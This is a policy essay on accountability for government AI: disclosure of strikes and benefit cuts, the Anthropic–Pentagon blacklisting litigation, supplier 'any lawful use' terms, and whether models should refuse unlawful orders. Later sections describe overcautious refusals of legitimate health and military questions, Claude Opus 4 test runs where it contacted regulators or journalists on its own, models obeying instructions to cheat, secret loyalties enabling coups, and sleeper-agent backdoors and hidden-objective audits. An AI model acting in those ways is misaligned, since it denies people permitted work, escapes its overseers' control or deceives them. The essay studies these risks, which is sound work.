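Delayed disclosure works well for a strike on a building, because the enemy already knows where the missile hit. Within 30 days the Pentagon could release what it had believed the building was, the year it last checked, whether software had proposed the target and how many civilians had died. It could leave out details about informants and satellites. The preliminary review of the Minab strike had reached a conclusion by early March, so a first account within 30 days is feasible. Delayed disclosure works badly for a mass cancellation of benefits, because people need to know the reason before their payments stop.

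Totals, by contrast, can reveal a bad rule applied to many people but hide a single grave error. If only one of the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in Iran had been a misidentified school, the published error rate would have been below 0.01%, concealing more than 150 deaths. For benefit cancellations, a weekly count of reversed decisions could quickly expose a bad rule. In the earlier example, the agency reversed 200 of 10,000 cancellations within 30 days. If it normally reversed 20, journalists and legislators would have a clear warning, although the count would still leave out the 300 people who were wrongly cut off and did not object.

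An independent decision on release matters most for the strike, because the file may embarrass the officials who hold it. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding* points to the information commissions that hear appeals against secrecy in many countries and some US states. The federal Freedom of Information Act does not provide for such a body, so a requester who is refused must sue. A commission would need security clearances and the power to order release. Britain's Information Commissioner can generally order release, but the law exempts intelligence agencies' material and lets ministers override some orders.

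An independent reviewer could ask whether publishing the benefits rule would help anyone cheat. That test would not have justified keeping Robodebt's income averaging secret. Knowing about the averaging would hardly have helped a fraudster, since the income figures came from tax records, but it would have helped lawyers see that the scheme was unlawful.

Secrecy should expire automatically so that a temporary delay doesn't become permanent. US rules already end the classification of most historically valuable records after 25 years, but that is far too long for a bereaved family or a voter to wait. The file on a military strike could be made public after a year unless an independent body agreed to an extension. For a benefits rule, the period should start when the agency adopts the rule, because a rule kept secret until it is retired may be in use for years.

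No single remedy works for both cases, but they can be combined:

| What to publish | One strike | 10,000 benefit cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| The system's existence and general rules | Before first use, without technical details | Before first use |
| Totals | Every three months: strikes, targets proposed by software, civilian deaths | Every week: cancellations, objections, reversals |
| Facts of the action | Within 30 days if civilians may have died | To each person, 30 days before payment stops |
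| What officials withheld at first | After a year, unless an independent body extends the period | After six months, except other people's personal data |

Cost is a weak objection to publication. The Pentagon estimates that its latest casualty report cost about $2,450 to prepare. That figure presumably excludes the investigations behind the report, but the armed forces need those anyway to learn from mistakes.

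### Does disclosure change conduct?

Some of the best evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes from drinking water. In 2008 the economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found that Massachusetts water suppliers cut their violations by 30% to 44% when they had to mail customers a yearly quality report. Families in Yemen can't influence the Pentagon the way those customers could influence their suppliers, by complaining to officials they had elected.

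Publicity has sometimes changed military policy too. On 29 August 2021 a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Shamsi testified that the government wrongly claimed for 19 days to have hit Islamic State operatives. It admitted the mistake a week after the New York Times published video evidence, but punished nobody. The next year, after further press investigations, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, with new staff and a dedicated centre.

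In other cases, disclosure had little effect. Drone strikes in Yemen continued after Farea al-Muslimi, a Yemeni activist, told a Senate hearing in 2013 about one that had hit his home village six days earlier. Publishing strike totals did not restrain Trump. In 2017 he reclassified parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which would have removed strikes there from the yearly summary. US forces reported more than 120 strikes in Yemen that year, over twice the combined 2016 total for all the countries the summary covered. Early press reports did not stop Robodebt either.

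Civilian agencies have changed more when publicity came with court action or a large financial cost. EPIC notes that after Michigan scrapped its faulty unemployment fraud system, the state made the new supplier deposit its source code so that an independent auditor could check the software's accuracy.

The Pentagon's reforms after Kabul did not last. Its centre for protecting civilians, which Congress requires, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm. According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*, the inspector general found that the Pentagon was violating its own policy and federal law.

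The next casualty report, due by 1 May 2027, should be the first to cover the 2026 war with Iran. Airwars, a monitoring group, recorded reports of civilian harm every day from 28 February to the ceasefire on 8 April. In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation, after using 13,629 munitions.

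## Can AI suppliers or AI systems refuse instructions?

Unlike an audit or a published report, a refusal comes before the action, so it can prevent irreversible harm. An AI supplier can decline to sell its model for certain uses and can train the model to refuse certain requests. US law currently gives both kinds of refusal little protection. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on limits in its contract, and a federal appeals court held that restrictions trained into a model can justify excluding its maker.

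### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side disputes these facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

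In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy prohibits it. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

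Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected that a commander under attack could not sensibly wait while someone called Anthropic for permission. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

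On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

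### Two statutes and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because each statute has its own procedure for challenges. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and the government appealed. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

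The government's evidence had also weakened. In March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic then produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then relied on the risk of a poisoned update, but conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

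The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The act covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*), and the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

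| Question | Judge Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | That designation and the wider bans are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

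The rulings on the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading. The courts disagree about the Pentagon's reasons. Lin relied on a four-page justification written after the announcement, Michael's friendly email and Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance". The appeals court relied on the fact that the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. Hegseth may have wanted the contract term and also been angry about the publicity, in which case each court is partly right.

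Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful limits in good faith. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reasoning could apply to ordinary features, such as a supplier's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. The court had not publicly ruled on the request by late November. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's August ruling (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

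Neither court decided whether the two excluded uses would be lawful, or whether a supplier has any right to keep such exclusions in a contract. Lin said explicitly that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and may end its contracts by lawful means. A company can therefore refuse to sell its systems for a particular use, and the government may respond by refusing to buy from it, but what further action the government may take remains unsettled.

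### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It described the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which it published on 28 February and revised on 2 March. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

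The contract's weapons limit is narrower than that summary. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's own rules. The March revision strengthened the surveillance limit by barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a further contract change to use the system.

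OpenAI relies more on engineering than on wording. It serves the model only from the cloud, runs its own safety software there and keeps staff with security clearances involved. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". His criticism is weak evidence because he runs a rival that had just lost the business, but outsiders cannot test OpenAI's claims either.

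Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard in February and has published no exceptions. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

| Supplier | General permission | Surveillance and weapons | How the supplier could enforce it |
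|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before March 2026 | Uses its policy allowed | Both excluded, whatever the law permits | By contract only |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Limits tied largely to existing law and Pentagon policy | Contract, its own safety software, cleared staff |
| Google, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of what the system is not intended for | No veto over lawful operations |
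| xAI | All lawful uses | No published limits | Nothing published |

Similar terms may spread to civilian work. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, proposed an "any lawful" use clause for its AI contracts. Under such a clause, a supplier could not impose limits on a benefits or immigration agency beyond those in law.

### The president's terms for suppliers

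In June 2026, NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, made the Pentagon's position policy for the whole national security establishment. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. A company may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

As far as the law allows, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress.

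The rule against disabling has a good security reason, since an enemy could steal a supplier's remote switch, and a supplier could go bankrupt or come under pressure from a foreign government. The rule would have had little effect on Anthropic, which had no such switch. It fits less easily with OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company runs and updates safety software between the user and the model. A stricter filter could count as degrading or materially modifying the system, so OpenAI might need permission to tighten its own safeguards.

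The memorandum leaves unclear how this applies to a model that declines a request because of its training. An agency could argue that the supplier has prevented the system's use. The supplier could reply that the model already declined such requests when the government tested and accepted it. The same paragraph of NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws", which would support a refusal to carry out an unlawful order.

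Agencies must also quickly bring in models from several suppliers. This protects the government from depending on a single company, and it reduces the effect of any one company's refusal.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two exclusions, which were promises that depended on the customer's honesty. Once it handed Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the requests, change the model or shut it down. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

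Those scores could still help an overseer. If the Pentagon or its contractor keeps them, an inspector general could ask for the thousand highest-scoring requests and read those first, instead of searching through millions of ordinary ones.

Suppliers sometimes learn from people how their AI systems are being used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Lin found it undisputed that, before the blacklisting, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The D.C. Circuit seems to have read the record differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Under either account, suppliers have learned that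 the government may hold such questions against them.

A supplier's employee with a clearance who finds evidence of a crime can report it to an inspector general or a congressional committee, and US law protects employees of defence contractors who do so. They can't take classified evidence to a newspaper, or even to their own manager if the manager has no clearance. OpenAI's cleared staff are better placed to report a crime than Anthropic's were, if they see enough of the requests. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

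Congress could go further and require suppliers to report suspected unlawful use to both an inspector general and a congressional committee. This would let suppliers raise concerns without giving them the power to block the use. The requirement would have to override, at least for these reports, Trump's November order that contractors clear their answers to Congress with the White House.

### Who should set the limits?

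Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The democratic argument behind this is serious, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not a company's chief executive. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The worry has a precedent from 2022, when Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to turn on Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, so one businessman's decision affected whether a government at war could carry out an operation.

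Defenders of refusal argue that a company need not sell everything it can make, that it often knows better than its customer how its product fails, and that its refusal does not stop the customer from buying elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". In 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, but the project continued and later helped select targets in Iran. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes seventeen former officials who told the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, because any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

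The case against letting suppliers refuse instructions is fairly weak when they refuse in advance, through an exclusion written into a contract, because the government can plan around it and buy another product. The case is strong when a supplier can interrupt an operation, or grant exceptions by telephone while it is under way, because that power puts a private company inside the chain of command.

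A third view is that neither side should settle the matter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued early in the dispute that Congress should write the rules for military AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum draws a line against unlawful surveillance without settling who has the authority to draw it.

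An "any lawful use" clause is only as protective as the law, and surveillance law has a well-known gap. US agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could use such records to follow millions of people, which a few analysts could never do. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant for many of these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. A law closing the gap would bind every agency and supplier, including the next supplier the Pentagon turned to.

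Legislatures should therefore set the lasting limits. But they may not act, or may write a ban with so many exceptions that it forbids little, as the Senate's draft surveillance clause does. Until Congress does better, suppliers' public refusals to allow certain uses are a useful stopgap, partly because a refusal like Anthropic's shows legislators which uses the law doesn't address.

### Orders that used to need many hands

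In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the elite unit they needed held back, the assault never took place, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that someone who wants to take or keep power unlawfully has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse, delay or tell others. If AI systems can do their work, a leader needs far fewer willing people.

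AI systems could help a leader or a small group carry out a coup in at least three ways. A head of state or a company's leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty that remains when the government uses it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack faster than anyone could respond. Proposed remedies include rules that AI systems must not assist a coup, independent tests for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions so that no one office controls them.

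The argument also applies to much smaller abuses. Two DOGE employees used a chatbot to sort humanities grants that programme staff and outside scholars had once read. They did not have to involve anyone who might have objected that an anthology of Holocaust fiction was not a diversity project.

Human refusal is a less reliable safeguard than it may seem, though. Soldiers obeyed Lieutenant Calley at My Lai, and Australian officials kept Robodebt going for years after lawyers warned that it was probably unlawful. People who do not refuse may still talk about what happened, and most of what is known about the Minab strike came from officials who talked. An AI system that refused every unlawful order would replace human refusal but not these disclosures.

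### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a partial replacement, that developers design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, even when their user orders it. The paper calls the alternative "AI henchmen", which obey their principals and break the law whenever it is useful and they are unlikely to be caught.

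O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights or treating them as people. A court could then ask whether an agent's action would have been unlawful if a human had done it. Today the law mostly punishes the person behind the machine, which works poorly for high officials because they may have immunity or expect a pardon, and the evidence may be secret. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think the case for these duties is strongest in government, and suggest that agencies should be allowed to use AI agents for important official work only if the agents reliably follow the law.

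A law-following agent could have prevented some of the failures described earlier, but not all. In the fictional flood-relief case, it would have stopped once it found claims missing from the new system. At Minab, the database listed a military site, so even a model that applied the law of war perfectly would have had no legal reason to object unless it also checked newer images. In the Robodebt case, an agent with access to the welfare legislation might have questioned the averaging of incomes, but officials could have answered with a confident and mistaken legal opinion.

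Law-following AI is most useful when an order is unlawful on the facts the system already has. It gives little protection against false data or a bad law. It would also need an authoritative source for disputed legal questions. Government lawyers often take a broader view of official powers than judges later do, so a system that accepted every opinion from the agency's own lawyers would refuse very few orders.

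### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 uses the many-hands argument and compares Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained through a fair process, whether it remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether the action depends on secrecy.

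OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by those of the business using the model, and then the user's. An official therefore cannot override OpenAI's basic rules by claiming authority in a message.

| Subject | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing power | Absolute ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control; judgement in lesser cases | No use that undermines human autonomy or erodes participation in civic processes |
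| Breaking the law | The rule of law is one of several values to weigh | The model must not engage in illegal activity |
| War crimes and mass surveillance | No separate absolute rule | Both on a list of harms the models should never facilitate |
| Form of resistance | Open refusal, without deceit or sabotage | Refusal within the order of authority |
| Reporting a user to outsiders | Ruled out for now unless authorised | The model must not act as an enforcer of law or morality |
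| Government versions | Covers only general-access models | Covers OpenAI's products, with no separate section on classified versions |

The last row matters most here. Claude Gov is a specialised model, so the constitution does not cover it, and Anthropic has not published an equivalent. The company announced in 2025 that Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified material. That is reasonable, since an analyst cannot use a model that refuses to process every document marked secret, but the public doesn't know which refusals remain. OpenAI has promised not to give the Pentagon models without safety training, but it has not published a full set of rules for the classified version either. Both companies could publish the list of orders their government models should refuse, and doing so would not reveal anything about operations.

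Neither developer wants its model to report wrongdoing on its own initiative. In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists when it was given evidence of serious fraud, access to email and instructions to act boldly. This gave Anthropic reason to be cautious, because a model that misread a document could report an innocent person.

### Do models refuse unlawful orders?

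There is little public evidence on whether AI models refuse unlawful orders that appear to come from an official with authority. The closest experiments concern ordinary dishonesty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people instructed either a human or an AI model to report die rolls or income for money. When the instruction was plainly to cheat, the models obeyed much more often than the humans did, even though the humans could earn more by obeying. This supports the worry that human refusals will be lost when AI systems replace people.

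The researchers also tested warnings. A ban on the specific form of cheating worked best when it appeared in the user's message, and general appeals to ethics worked less well. An official who intends to break the law will not include such a ban, so the restriction has to come from training or from a setting the official cannot change. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

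Models also refuse requests they should fulfill. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter limits on subjects such as dangerous germs, would not answer some of their questions. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were deliberate. But the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as evidence that the Pentagon's fears were reasonable, since a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

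Refusals are an even bigger problem with military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), from the defence company EdgeRunner AI, tested 31 public models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of them. The company sells military models and has an interest in showing that ordinary ones are unusable, but the figure is consistent with the public health agency's experience. The researchers also removed most refusals from an openly available model with little loss of skill at other military tasks, so a government that wants an obedient model can make one.

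A better test would use pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact, such as whether the deletion schedule has been met. Testers would count how often the model refuses the unlawful version and how often it refuses the lawful one. Even a low rate of refusing lawful orders matters, because most orders are lawful. If officials give 10,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and the model refuses 90% of the unlawful ones and 2% of the rest, it stops nine unlawful orders and about 200 lawful ones. About 96% of its refusals are then mistakes, and officials would soon learn to treat a refusal as a nuisance, much as they learn to click through a warning.

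### What a model cannot know, and whom it answers to

A model usually sees only a small part of an operation, so it may follow an unlawful instruction or refuse a lawful one. An official can divide an unlawful plan into steps that look harmless, such as separate requests for addresses, travel times and a list of people who live alone. The official can also lie about the purpose or invent an approval. Conversely, an order that looks like murder may be a lawful strike whose justification is in a file the model isn't allowed to read. Access to more records would reduce both errors, but it would also give the system more secrets and more power.

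Hidden loyalties are even harder to detect, because a model might refuse correctly for years and then obey one particular person. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Auditors can sometimes detect a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model that had one. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, and the team that could only send it questions did not.

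The Pentagon's tests of Claude mostly compare its answers with expected ones, which is closer to what the unsuccessful team did. The Pentagon's fear of a poisoned update was therefore not absurd, though the Pentagon had no evidence against Anthropic and the same risk applies to every supplier. Officials who adapt a model in secret could also make it loyal to themselves. Outside auditors would need access to the final government version and its training records, not just the model the supplier delivered.

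The most difficult objection is that no one can hold a model to account for refusing. A soldier who refuses an order may have to defend that choice before a court-martial, where a judge can decide who was right. The model's developer also wrote its rules without a vote. Soldiers decide separately, so one soldier's mistake affects a single post, but a flaw in a model's training could make thousands of copies refuse a lawful order, or obey an unlawful one, at the same time.

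This objection is much weaker if a refusal only sends the decision back to people. The model would decline its part and give the legal reason, and the log would record both. A lawyer outside the chain of command could then confirm or overrule the refusal, and an official who went ahead would have to sign for the act by name. At 200 mistaken refusals per 10,000 orders, these reviews would be manageable for planned strikes, deletions and benefit cuts, but missile defence leaves no time for them.

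Protecting refusals of unlawful instructions needs a statute because, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks can itself make its developer a supply-chain risk, whatever the developer's motive. Congress could bar agencies from excluding a supplier over a refusal to carry out an unlawful instruction, and require them to preserve a model's refusal of such instructions when they adapt it for their own use.
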